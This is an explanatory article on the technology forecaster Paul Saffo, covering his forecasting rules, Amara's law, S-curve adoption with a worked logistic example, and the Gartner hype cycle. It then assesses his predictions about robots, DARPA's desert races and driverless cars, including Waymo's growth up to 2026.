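# Paul Saffo on forecasting artificial intelligence and robots

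## Who Paul Saffo is and what he means by a forecast

Paul Saffo (born 1954) is an American technology forecaster who has worked in Silicon Valley since the 1980s. He studies how inventions come into ordinary use, and his best-known saying is "never mistake a clear view for a short distance". The saying reflects his claim that people expect a new technology too soon, lose faith in it when it comes late, and are then surprised by how far it goes. Saffo has applied this claim to personal computers, the internet, robots, driverless cars and artificial intelligence.

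Saffo came to forecasting through law. He studied a mixture of anthropology, computer science and the history of science at Harvard, then took degrees at Cambridge and Stanford Law School. In Educom Review's *Paul Saffo Interview* (1998), he explained that law had looked like the place where technology and society met. It was, but the daily life of a lawyer bored him. He called the experience his first lesson in forecasting because he had got the large picture right and the details wrong.

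In 1984 Saffo began working under Roy Amara at the Institute for the Future, a California nonprofit that makes long-range forecasts for large companies and government agencies. By the mid-1990s he was a director there and a favourite of reporters. Edge's *Digerati* (1996), a chapter from John Brockman's book of computer industry profiles, collects his contemporaries' opinions of him. Stewart Brand, who later helped start the Long Now Foundation, thought nobody in the business gave better quotes. The columnist John Dvorak said that Saffo, like other futurists, was "wrong most of the time".

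Saffo later taught forecasting at Stanford, and Edge's biography lists him as chair of the Future Studies and Forecasting track at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school devoted to fast-moving technologies. The school was a slightly odd fit for him, because in Adler's *InfoWorld Futures Project Interview* (1997) he had denied that individual technologies spread any faster than they used to. He thought life feels faster because more of them are changing at once. The Long Now Foundation, which is building a mechanical clock inside a Texas mountain to run for 10,000 years, suits him better. He has sat on its board for 25 years, according to Hsu Untied's *Paul Saffo, Forecaster and Futurist*.

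### Forecasters and futurists

People usually call Saffo a futurist, though he has long asked them not to. One reason is that he sees futurists as advocates for a certain kind of outcome and himself as a "professional bystander", as he put it in a newspaper interview quoted in Boing Boing's *Paul Saffo interview* (2006). He said he has opinions about what should happen but tries to keep them out of his judgement of what will. He also dislikes the word's history, which he traces to an Italian movement of the early twentieth century with ties to fascism.

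He also objects to prediction itself. He told Adler that someone who predicts assumes the future is already written and that people can at most peek at the plan, which would be pointless because nobody could change it. A forecaster assumes that several outcomes are possible and that people can make some more likely than others by thinking about them. A year later he told Educom Review that prediction was the "cardinal sin" of his business and "logically impossible".

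Saffo's argument works only against predictions made with certainty, not against statements of probability. A weather service that gives a 70% chance of rain assumes nothing about fate, and Saffo himself gives looking out of the window at the weather as a model of common-sense forecasting.

The idea of the forecaster as a detached bystander also conflicts somewhat with the idea that a forecaster's work helps people change what happens. McGee's *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting*, an account of a talk Saffo gave in Phoenix in 2005, mostly resolves this conflict. In that account, the forecaster observes, tries to bound the uncertainties, and frames the choices that might influence the outcome, but other people make those choices.

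Saffo sometimes makes predictions himself. In the same 1998 interview in which he condemns prediction, he says the owners of news sites like MSNBC will eventually "pull the plug". *Talk by Paul Saffo* (Nehrlich, 2004) reports his prediction that the telephone's touch-tone pad would disappear. These lapses are useful because flat statements are the easiest to check. He also hasn't shed the label "futurist". *Essays*, his own list of writings and talks, includes a 2021 talk called "A Futurist's View on Climate Change", and he now jokes that he is a "futurist with a past".

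### The cone of uncertainty

Saffo pictures a forecast as a cone that starts at the present and widens toward the future. Its width at any date represents the range of things that might have happened by then. The cone widens because uncertainty grows with time. In *Embracing Uncertainty*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Saffo (2008) said that the next decade holds more surprises than next week. The forecaster's job is to find the cone's edges. This requires a date, so when a client asks what will happen with some technology, Saffo first asks for the time frame. In 1998 he said that he mostly looked three to ten years ahead, and occasionally as far as fifty.

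Besides the width of the cone, a forecaster has to know how much detail the evidence supports. Saffo's example is hypertext, text with links from one document to another. In 1986 and 1987 the experts expected it to reach the public on CD-ROMs that people would buy. It reached the public through the World Wide Web instead, and among the things people then bought there were paper books. The experts were right about the general direction but wrong about the product. They would have made a better forecast by stating which part was firm and which was a guess.

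Saffo finds the edges by using wild cards, outlandish possibilities that a forecaster deliberately puts on the map. They push the edges outward and get people used to the thought of surprise. Calling a strange idea a wild card also lets someone voice it without ridicule. He recommends science fiction as a source, partly because teenagers who read it grow up and build what they read about. Forecasters need wild cards because clients believe only plausible forecasts, but implausible things can happen. For example, Nehrlich reports Saffo's guess that the Wright brothers, who built an aircraft for one person, would have believed in a private plane for everyone but laughed at the idea that the Boeing 747 would come first.

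SKMurphy's *Paul Saffo on Forecasting Innovation in Silicon Valley*, a report of a 2007 talk, makes a fair criticism of this method. Saffo's cone seems to follow a single trend, or one trend that gives way to the next, but important changes often come from several developments combined. In naval gunnery, for example, better gun barrels, better optics and a gear that compensated for the ship's roll together raised the rate of effective fire about 175-fold in six years. A forecaster who drew a cone around any one of these developments would have missed that increase. SKMurphy would rather compare rival hypotheses.

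Saffo is aware of the point. He explained the Web as a collision between hypertext and the internet, each of which had been around for some twenty years. But the criticism does apply to his summaries of recent history, which tend to give each decade one technology (the microprocessor for the 1980s, the laser for the 1990s, cheap sensors for the 2000s).

The cone partly answers Dvorak's jibe, because someone who maps a range of outcomes isn't refuted whenever one favoured outcome fails to arrive. But events may still land outside the cone, or the forecaster may draw it so wide that it excludes nothing. The second failure is much harder to catch, especially since Saffo puts no probabilities inside the cone in these interviews and talks.

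### The rules

Saffo set out his method in "Six Rules for Effective Forecasting", a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. His list had seven rules in a 2005 talk in Phoenix and eight in a January 2008 talk in San Francisco.

| Matter | Phoenix, 2005 | San Francisco, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Early signs | Hunt for prodromes | Look for indicators |
| History | Look back twice as far as forward | Look back twice as far |
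| Wishes | Be indifferent | Be indifferent |
| Error | Prove yourself wrong | Assume you are wrong, and forecast often |
| Slow starts | Overnight successes come out of twenty years of failure | Change is never linear; cherish failure |
| Range of outcomes | Tell a story or draw a map | Use wild cards; embrace uncertainty |
| Restraint | Know when not to forecast | No equivalent |

In medicine, a prodrome is a symptom that comes before the disease proper. By 2008 Saffo had replaced the word with "indicator", which he explained as a thing that doesn't fit. He showed the 2007 audience two early television remote controls, one essentially a flashlight and the other a device that played tones. He said the question to ask about such objects was what they meant, rather than whether they would succeed or why they hadn't. He treated the $100 laptop, a cheap computer designed for poor countries, in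 the same way. It might well fail, but it had already provoked competitors to aim for $99. The weakness of the rule is that oddities are everywhere, and it is much easier to see which ones were indicators after the change has come.

The rule about looking back can be read loosely as advice to study more history than feels necessary, which fits a man who describes himself as a historian of technologies that don't exist yet. McGee reads it more strictly, as a correction for compound growth, with the change of the last ten years as a guide to the change of the next five. If a quantity grows by a factor *x* every *n* years, then relative to today's level it will add *x* − 1 over the next *n* years, and it added 1 − 1/*x*² over the past 2*n* years. Leaving aside the case of no growth, the two are equal when *x*² − *x* − 1 = 0, so *x* is about 1.62. This means growth of about 10% a year for a five-year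 forecast and about 2.4% a year for a twenty-year forecast. No single growth rate makes the rule exact for every forecast length, so it is a rule of thumb. For a technology that doubles every year or two, the change of the last ten years will badly understate the change of the next five.

"Be indifferent" means that forecasters should take the bystander's attitude and not confuse what they want with what is likely. Saffo's example in 2008 was the Christians who have expected the end of the world for 2,000 years.

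The rule about error is the most demanding. In 1998 he gave his motto as "strong opinions weakly held", meaning that a forecaster should quickly reach the best conclusion the available information allows, then search systematically for whatever would prove it wrong. He thought most people do the reverse, taking forever to form an opinion and then defending it against the evidence. In the 2005 version he added that many weak pieces of evidence pointing the same way may support a forecast, but a forecaster looking for a strong piece should look for one that disproves it. Without the second part the advice would be dangerous, since anyone who looks for weak signs in favour of an idea will find them. Saffo has reversed himself in public at least once. In a 2008 essay for Edge he recalled his early belief that computers would never take over his kind of forecasting, wrote "I was mistaken", and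 said that he now expected the best forecasters to be machines.

"Know when not to make a forecast" is the first rule in the 2005 list but is missing from the 2008 talk. Saffo illustrated it by contrasting Apple's Knowledge Navigator, a video of an imaginary future computer, with the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of a working mouse and working hypertext. McGee is not quite sure what Saffo meant, but suggests that the video presented a vision to inspire inventors, while the demonstration raised real uncertainties for planners to consider. If McGee is right, the rule is compatible with the later advice to forecast often, because forecasters should revise their forecasts in response to actual events, but not in response to a well-made picture of the future.

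### The clear view and the short distance

The saying is older than either list. Saffo used it in the 1997 interview with Adler, where he called it the most important rule of forecasting. He said he learned it as a small child from an old cowboy where he grew up, but he did not name the cowboy, and he is the only source for the story. He had expressed a similar idea two years earlier, when he told Frontline (1995) that revolutions take time, that the information revolution would need several decades, and that people should not mistake the arrival of web browsers for the revolution itself.

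National Academies' *Paul Saffo* (2026), a profile published that March and revised in August, explains the image. A traveller on a ridge can see a distant peak perfectly and still know very little about the canyons and rough ground in between. Clear air makes the peak look nearer than it is, because people judge distance partly by haze. The peak stands for a new technology in everyday use, and the hidden ground for everything that has to happen first. Saffo made the same point directly in 1997, when he said that something can seem "terribly obvious and terribly necessary" and still not happen quickly. He asked Adler to think of all the things that had seemed obvious in 1980 and that people were still waiting for.

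The saying is about timing. Someone who uses it against an excited forecast accepts the predicted outcome but disputes its date. Saffo has kept to it for almost thirty years. According to *Top 10 Paul Saffo Insights* (Kelley, 2009), he recast it in 2009 as "the innovators' trap", and the 2026 profile gives it as his guiding principle.

The saying, though, covers only half of what Saffo believes. It is a warning against expecting things too soon, and it leaves out the surprise that comes afterwards. He makes that point separately, for example when he told Hsu Untied that technological changes usually take forever to arrive and then happen all at once. His old boss combined both points in one remark.

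### Roy Amara's remark

Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an engineer. Boing Boing's *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (2008), an obituary by a colleague, records that he joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1952, worked there on an early computer called ERMA, and helped Engelbart with the proposals that led to Engelbart's laboratory. He left in 1970 to become president of the Institute for the Future. His remark, now called Amara's law, is that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run.

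Nobody seems to know exactly when Amara first made the remark. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) gives 1978 without naming a document. The fullest account is in a note from Saffo to the writer Matt Ridley, which Ridley prints as a footnote in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Saffo expects that the remark first appeared in a report from the 1960s or perhaps the 1970s, and he is certain that he wrote it down in his own research journals in the mid-1980s. He also misdates Amara's death to the early 2000s in the note, so the decade is only approximate.

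The idea was already in circulation. Futility Closet also quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1965 cited "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. In his note, Saffo finds vaguer forms of the observation as far back as the early 1900s, and a fuller treatment in the work of Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* founded the modern study of how new things spread. He credits Amara with stating it crisply and tying it to business forecasting. He says Amara regarded it as an observation rather than a law and was a little uncomfortable to see his name on it.

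In the 2008 talk, Saffo grouped Amara's thought and the cowboy's under one rule, "Change is never linear". He argued that people expect steady progress, but technologies follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then speeding up and finally levelling off.

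## Why forecasts of new technology first run ahead and then fall behind

In the 2004 talk that Nehrlich attended, Saffo said that straight-line thinking makes people wrong twice. People expect steady progress, which is a straight line on a graph. At first this line lies above the S-curve, so they expect too much. Later the curve rises above the line, so they expect too little.

### A worked example

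The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve:

A(t) = 100 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

A(t) is the percentage of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t. The ceiling of 100 assumes that every possible user eventually adopts it. The growth rate k sets how steep the curve is, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The year t0 is the inflection point in the strict sense, when adoption is at half its ceiling and growing fastest. Saffo uses "inflection point" loosely to mean take-off, which comes some years earlier.

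The logistic curve bends because it has a growth term and a damping term, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021). Its slope in any year is k × A × (1 − A/100). The factor A rises as more people adopt the technology and others copy them, while the factor in brackets shrinks as fewer people are left to adopt it.

Suppose k is 0.4 per year and t0 is 20. These numbers are illustrative and not Saffo's. The table compares the resulting adoption with three straight-line forecasts, all in percent.

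| Year | Actual adoption | Steady 2.5 points a year | Slope of year 10 extended | Slope of year 20 extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 25 | 1.8 | – |
| 15 | 12 | 37.5 | 5 | – |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 50 |
| 25 | 88 | 62.5 | 12 | 100 |
| 30 | 98 | 75 | 16 | 150 |

Someone who expects steady growth of 2.5 percentage points a year makes both of the errors Saffo describes. In year 10 they expect 25% and find 1.8%. In year 20 they expect 50% and happen to be right, and in year 25 they expect 62.5% and find 88%.

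### Where the early optimism comes from

The trouble with this explanation is that nobody watching the technology would have estimated growth at 2.5 points a year. In year 10, adoption is growing by only 0.7 points a year. Extending that slope gives about 9% in year 20, when the true figure is 50%. A person who projects a straight line from what they see will expect too little from the start. McGee makes a similar point, taken from the computer scientist Alan Kay, that early straight-line projections of a slow-growing epidemic such as AIDS are too low.

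So linear thinking alone doesn't produce early overestimates. The most likely second cause is a vivid picture of the finished technology. Someone who has seen a good demonstration starts by imagining the product in every home, then guesses a date that is too early, which makes their forecast line too steep. The cowboy's saying warns against this mistake, which has little to do with whether people think in lines or curves.

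SKMurphy reports that Saffo said civilians in Silicon Valley are surprised once and most technologists twice, which fits this account. Civilians expect new things not to work, so they are surprised when one finally does. Technologists at first underestimate how long a technology will take. They become despondent when it is close to taking off, move on to something else, and then underestimate how widely the technology spreads. In the table, the civilians' expectations resemble the column that extends the slope of year 10. The technologists' line starts steeper because they begin with a vision.

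Despondency, as well as the shape of the adoption curve, often leads people to underestimate a technology later on. In the worked example, a forecast of steady growth of more than about 3.5 points a year, and so of universal use within 28 years, never falls below the curve. An enthusiast who expected universal use within twenty years would have been too optimistic throughout, and could have ended up underestimating the technology only after lowering that expectation.

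Straight-line forecasts can also fail at the top of the curve. In year 20 adoption grows by 10 percentage points a year, and extending that slope gives 100% in year 25 and an impossible 150% in year 30. Saffo said in a November 2008 keynote, summarised in *convergence 08 paul saffo key note* (2008), that the upward bend surprises some people and the later levelling off surprises others. He had told Adler in 1997 that start-up companies forget the curve is symmetrical. Amara's law does not cover this late optimism, though it probably costs investors more than any other kind.

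### Twenty years to an overnight success

Saffo likes to say that it takes twenty years to become an overnight success. Engelbart demonstrated the mouse and graphical interface in 1968. They reached the mass market with Apple's Macintosh in 1984 and became commonplace with Microsoft Windows in 1990. SKMurphy's *Another Perspective on Paul Saffo's Forecasting Talk Aug 28*, a second report of the 2007 talk, adds the example of the internet, which was almost twenty years old when its steep growth began in 1988.

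Saffo blames the delay on people. In 2004 he said that they are stubborn and hate change, and that twenty to thirty years is about how long a new generation takes to grow up comfortable with a technology. INSEAD Knowledge's *A new era for innovations*, a report of a later talk, gives a milder explanation, that people need time to fit new things into their routines.

Saffo's number has varied. He earlier spoke of a thirty-year rule, which Shorenstein Center's *Paul Saffo, at The Institute For The Future* sets out decade by decade. In the first decade the technology leaves the laboratory, and the first wave often fails. In the second it starts to take hold, with more failures, and in the third it becomes commonplace. Some of his other examples were faster than either rule allows. Client-server computing, in which desktop machines draw on a central one, dates from the 1980s and had led to the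 Web by the mid-1990s. File sharing between personal computers became the music service Napster almost immediately. Saffo told the 2004 audience that the cycle seemed to be quickening, which is hard to reconcile with his claim seven years earlier that technologies spread no faster than before. It is also hard to reconcile with a delay that depends only on the length of a human generation, since such a delay shouldn't shrink.

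Even in the long flat part of an S-curve, adoption grows quickly relative to its size. In the worked example it grows by almost half every year from the beginning, rising more than fiftyfold in the first ten years, from 0.03% to 1.8%. Hardly anyone outside the industry would notice, but a forecaster who tracked the ratio of each year's adoption to the last would, and that may be the most practical use of the formula.

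Saffo draws business advice from the twenty-year rule, which is to look for something that has been failing for twenty years and build on it for a quick success. His examples suggest two reasons this could work. Failure can leave useful people behind, as when interactive television collapsed in the early 1990s and put programmers skilled in multimedia out of work just as the Web needed them. Obstacles can also disappear. "Push" technology, which sends users material they haven't requested, was a disaster while most people had slow dial-up connections and paid for their time online, but always-on broadband later removed those obstacles.

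At the World Innovation Forum he went further and called a field that had failed consistently for twenty years "a guaranteed success". That doesn't follow, because even if every success had twenty years of failure behind it, most fields with that record might go on failing. In one example Kelley recorded at the same event, Lucasfilm's online world Habitat failed, others failed after it, and then Second Life took off. But Second Life remained a niche product. The push example suggests that asking why a thing failed, and whether the reason still holds, is much more useful than counting the years of failure.

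### The hype cycle

Saffo's account of enthusiasm, despondency and surprise resembles the hype cycle, a chart the consultancy Gartner has published since 1995. In the chart, expectations rise after a breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations", collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and partly recover as people learn what the technology is good for.

People often confuse the S-curve, which tracks use or sometimes performance, with the hype cycle, which tracks expectations. In the standard picture, an S-curve never falls. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, place most of the hype curve before adoption begins. In the worked example, expectations might peak in year 5, when 0.25% of possible users have the technology, and bottom out in year 12 or so, shortly before use rises steeply. Saffo describes this combination, but the logistic formula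 can't produce it because the formula doesn't include expectations.

The literature has only sketched how the curves affect each other, according to *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025). But money raised during a boom can help later adoption. The Economist, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), gives the British railways as a classic case. Investors lost heavily in the crash, but the companies used the capital they had already raised to build the network. Telecoms firms likewise laid fibre-optic cable during the dotcom bubble, and the cable outlasted the bubble.

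Studies have cast doubt on whether most technologies go through Gartner's cycle. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, tracked 46 technologies in Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar cells and a type of power plant that turns fuel into gas before burning it, they also compared Gartner's results with counts of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to base it on an explicit mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and reported "incongruences".

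The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The 1995 chart included object-oriented programming, now so common that nobody remarks on it, and "emergent computing", which has disappeared from public view. It also showed speech recognition as nearly ready, but that took decades longer to mature. His firm, Icon Ventures, wrote in its summary, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, that Gartner's predictions have held up "not that well".

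The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to wide use. Of those that fall into the trough, about six in ten do not recover. Cloud computing and social media spread without a general bust. Home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes boomed but have not really recovered.

These figures are rough because they rely on Gartner's placements, which the other studies criticised. Gartner also picks technologies that people are already discussing, so its charts probably miss many that spread quietly or died unnoticed. The cycle does have some support. In a study cited by Shi and Herniman, Alkemade and Suurs examined several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of hype and disappointment for all three fuels they covered. However, *Hype and Adoption of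 Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that few studies have tested the cycle on data gathered as events unfolded, and that substitute measures such as web traffic often miss what people felt and expected.

New technologies do go through booms and disappointments, but only a minority seem to go through the full cycle. A trough is not good evidence that a recovery is coming. If The Economist's estimate is about right, the chance of recovery is slightly less than even.

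### GPS and the trouble with Amara's law

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) illustrates Amara's law with the Global Positioning System (GPS). The United States began launching GPS satellites in 1978 so that its armed forces could place bombs precisely. Its forces first used GPS this way in war in 1991, with promising results, but many in the military distrusted it through the 1990s and accepted it only in the early 2000s. The programme came close to cancellation several times. Today GPS guides aircraft and helps to synchronise the electrical grid. Farmers use it to decide which seed to plant in each part of a field, and Brooks's watch uses it to record which side of the street he ran along.

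The example fits the law well, and the delay of twenty-odd years fits Saffo's rule, but the early disappointment and the later surprise concerned different uses. The military was disappointed because the accurate bombing it expected came late, whereas the later surprise was the range of civilian uses, most of which nobody had thought of in 1978. No single S-curve shows this, since a graph of accurate bombing would level off without including civilian uses such as wristwatches. The larger long-run surprises may often be of this kind, in which case a forecaster who draws the right curve for the original use will still miss them.

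Amara's law also gives no dates. Brooks asks how long the long term is, and observes that an optimist and a pessimist can read the law differently. In the worked example, a forecast of 2.5 points a year goes from too high to too low in year 20, but a forecast of 2 points does so in about year 19 and a forecast of 3.3 in about year 23. The boundary between short and long run therefore depends on the forecast as well as the technology. Without dates, a believer can say of any late technology that its long run hasn't started. The law becomes testable only when somebody writes down what they expect, by when, and how they will measure it.

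Fitting an S-curve to the early data instead of a line usually doesn't solve the problem. Sandberg and colleagues show that early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate k but almost none about the ceiling or the inflection point. In some S-curves, growth is purely exponential until adoption reaches half its ceiling. Until adoption passes 2%, even perfect data then can't distinguish a product that will stop at 4% from one that will reach everyone. Market researchers face the same difficulty. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) points out that the standard models need sales figures that extend through the peak of yearly adoption, and by then the inflection point has arrived.

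Such fits also tend to place the inflection point too early and the ceiling too low. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point was close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling tend toward twice the current level, and the true ceiling is often far higher. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many others have since predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising. A forecaster who understands Saffo's lesson about S-curves can therefore still underestimate long-run growth by deciding too early that the curve is about to level off.

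The most serious objection is that the examples are all technologies that succeeded. The mouse, the internet and GPS took off, so their early critics look short-sighted. If GPS had been cancelled in the 1990s, nobody would cite it, and its doubters would have been right. Brooks concedes that not every technology gets underestimated in the long term, and the Shorenstein Center's version of the thirty-year rule applies only "if it's a successful technology at all". To test Amara's law fairly, someone would have to list every technology that excited people in a given year and follow them all, including the failures. The Gartner charts come closest to such a list, and on The Economist's figures most of the technologies that disappointed people stayed disappointing.

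Saffo responds to such doubts by arguing that a forecast exists to guide action. In *Strong Opinions weakly held*, Saffo (2008) writes that forecasters should not attempt "illusory certainty", which is why his rules call for frequent revision. Sandberg and colleagues agree about this purpose. They think improving decisions matters more than being right, so they worry most about curve fits that wrongly indicate a turning point.

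Frequent revision helps with timing. In the worked example, a forecaster who extends the current slope one year at a time, updating the slope each year, is always off by less than one percentage point, while extending the slope of year 10 for ten years gives an error of 41 points. Real data would be noisier, and a company that needs ten years to build and pay for a factory can't use a one-year forecast. Revision also can't make a list of successes representative when the failures are missing from it.

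According to SKMurphy's second report, Saffo's rule of thumb for acting under this uncertainty is that betting on slow change is always safer than betting on a sudden shift. In the example, someone who bets every year that adoption will rise by less than five percentage points wins for the first sixteen years, then loses for the next eight, when two thirds of all possible users adopt the technology.

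## Saffo's forecasts for robots and driverless cars

Saffo predicted both sudden and slow change in robotics. He told the Long Now audience in January 2008 that the decade was heading for a "robot takeoff". In October 2010 he wrote that ordinary people would get a robot car "no time soon".

### The desert races and the Roomba survey

Saffo's main indicator was a pair of races for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised them because more than a decade of military-funded research had produced "only a few slow and clumsy prototypes" by 2002, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the winner of a 142-mile race. No vehicle finished, and Saffo recalled that only four got off the starting line. For a second race in October 2005, DARPA doubled the prize and set a new course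 of 132 miles. All 23 robots started and five finished. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

Five vehicles finished the course, as DARPA also reports, but only four beat the ten-hour limit for the prize. Some accounts count only those four. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, writes in *Toward Robotic Cars* that four robots returned within the allotted time.

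Saffo saw the races as an example of how inflection points are "tiptoeing past us all the time". He was using the term loosely, to describe a change in capability. Within eighteen months robots had gone from failing in the first few miles to completing a desert course, but nobody was using a driverless car in daily life, so the adoption curve hadn't begun to rise.

He added that while the robots were crossing the desert, 108 human-driven cars collided in fog on a nearby freeway. The pile-up shows why people might want robot drivers, but not when they would get them. Saffo had warned in 1997 that necessary things can be slow to happen.

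His other indicator was a survey of owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Two thirds had given the machine a personal name, and a third took it on vacation. The names are weak evidence of anything new, since people also name boats and cars, but few people take an ordinary vacuum cleaner on vacation. The survey suggests that people would accept robots at home and even grow fond of them, which removes one possible obstacle, but building a household robot that could do much more than vacuum was a harder problem.

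### From cheap sensors to a robot takeoff

Saffo expected robots soon because sensors were becoming cheap. In *Sensors*, Saffo (1997) argued that the technology that defines a decade is usually an old invention that has suddenly become cheap enough for ordinary products. His indicator was the theft of airbags from cars in Los Angeles, which thieves took because each contained an expensive accelerometer. Engineers could by then build an accelerometer on a single chip for a couple of dollars, so he thought airbags would soon be too cheap to be worth stealing.

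He then argued that sensors would lead to robots, because once people give computers eyes and ears, they will want the computers to respond to what they sense by moving things in the physical world. He expected that autonomous successors to military drones would become "annoyingly commonplace" and that armies would turn them into weapons. Saffo (2002), in *Expert Voice*, called the Predator drone a "sensor-rich flying robot", although pilots flew it from a trailer miles away. Small drones are now common in wars and in parks, so this part of his argument has held up.

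The racing robots fit it less well. Their long-range laser scanners cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 each. Much of the robots' progress came from software, which a forecaster who followed only sensor prices would have missed. Stanley's lasers could see only about 26 metres ahead, too short a distance for driving fast. The software therefore used the lasers to find a patch of safe ground just in front of the car, learned the colour and texture of that patch, and searched the camera image for similar ground farther away. It repeated this ten times a second. The method extended the car's view by up to 200 metres and let it travel at almost 40 miles an hour.

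The 1997 essay also contains a good argument against the 2008 forecast. Saffo wrote that people see the future as if through a telephoto lens, which makes distant objects look close to nearer ones, so they crowd together developments that have to follow one another. To avoid this, he sorted effects by order. The first-order effect of the combustion engine was the horseless carriage, which everyone was trying to build. The traffic jam came second, suburbs third, and huge urban regions such as the Los Angeles basin fourth. He put autonomous machines among the fourth-order effects of sensors, and thought people might still be feeling the effects of sensors 50 years later. By 2008 he expected the robots sooner, at the end of the decade.

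### The 2010 article on Google's cars

In October 2010 the public learned that Google had been testing eight driverless cars, which had covered more than 140,000 miles in a year on roads from freeways to busy downtown streets. In *Google Robot Car*, Saffo (2010) wrote that Thrun, who now led Google's team, had achieved what even the most optimistic experts had thought was five to ten years off, and then made several forecasts.

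| Saffo's claim in 2010 | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Robot cars will not reach showrooms soon | Right |
| Researchers should lower their estimate of at least two decades before robot cars are common | Undecided until about 2030 |
| A shared car that fetches its rider will not arrive soon | Right, but he misjudged the order of events |
| The military will miss its 2015 goal for robotic convoys | Right |
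| Convoys behind a human-driven truck need only production engineering | Wrong |
| Full autonomy will evolve out of driver aids | Wrong for robotaxis, open for private cars |

Saffo wrote that robot cars for ordinary consumers might lie beyond "the second term of the Jenna Bush administration". Jenna Bush, a daughter of President George W. Bush, reached the minimum age for a president in late 2016, so the second term in his joke could have ended in January 2025 at the earliest. Chris Urmson, the technical lead of Google's project, was more optimistic a year later. In Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training*, he called a decade "a safe estimate" for adoption, though he thought it was really hard to say. A decade later, carmakers were still selling cars that needed a human ready to take over, so "no time soon" was right, whatever dealers sell next. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's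 project, sells rides in its cars but does not sell the cars to consumers.

Before Google's announcement, researchers generally thought robot cars would not be common on highways for at least twenty years, which meant 2030 or later. Saffo said this estimate would have to come down, but he did not say by how much.

Robotaxis have since become a real business. By October 2026 Waymo operated in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). That month it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Its fleet had about 4,000 cars, and it reportedly planned to have five times as many in fourteen months (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In California alone Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record,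 But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

These are still very few cars, though a resident of San Francisco might call them commonplace. Thrun put the number of cars in the world at more than 800 million around 2010. If Waymo meets its plan and then keeps multiplying its fleet by five every fourteen months, it will reach 1% of that number in about 2032. Robot cars could become a common sight sooner, because a taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car, and because Waymo has serious competitors. Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) names two Chinese competitors, WeRide and Pony.ai.

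Waymo's recent growth has been uneven, though. It took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides fell by 3% between the second and third quarters. September's weekly average was a record, but only about 8% above April's. In February, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the moment "an inflection point" and said Waymo would pass a million paid US rides a week by the end of the year (Claims Journal, 2026). In September, California supplied about a third of that number. The old consensus seems more reasonable now than it did in 2010.

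Thrun imagined a car-sharing service whose driverless cars would come to the customer. Saffo doubted that such a service would arrive soon, which was reasonable, since Waymo opened one to the public near Phoenix ten years later. But he treated the idea as a distant addition to car-sharing, and it turned out to be how the public first got to use driverless cars.

Saffo came close to explaining why when he pointed out that car sharing would let a company put equipment in ordinary cars that was otherwise too expensive for anything but a high-end BMW, because many customers would pay for it. He applied this argument to collision avoidance and traffic alerts. It is even stronger for full self-driving equipment, which also saves the cost of a driver.

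Thrun hoped that shared robot cars would reduce the number of cars needed. They may still do so, but they drive many miles empty to pick people up. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider. In the terms of Saffo's 1997 essay, the robotaxi is the first-order effect, and traffic from empty cars could be a second-order effect.

Saffo's least careful forecast was about army convoys. DARPA had hoped that its races would lead to fully robotic convoys by 2015. Congress wanted a third of military ground vehicles to be unmanned by then, according to Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004). Saffo correctly said that the generals would not get their convoys in time. He thought they would instead get lines of unmanned supply trucks, each led by a truck with a human driver. He wrote that the technology already existed and that the rest was "just a matter of production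 engineering".

Sixteen years later the US Army is still working on prototypes. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2012 that several efforts to meet commanders' urgent requests for unmanned ground vehicles had not led to a full-scale development programme. The Army set up a demonstration of leader-follower trucks in 2017, but by June 2023 it was turning to commercial technology instead (Breaking Defense, 2023). Officials hoped to have autonomous trucks in the fleet as soon as 2027, budgets permitting, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025).

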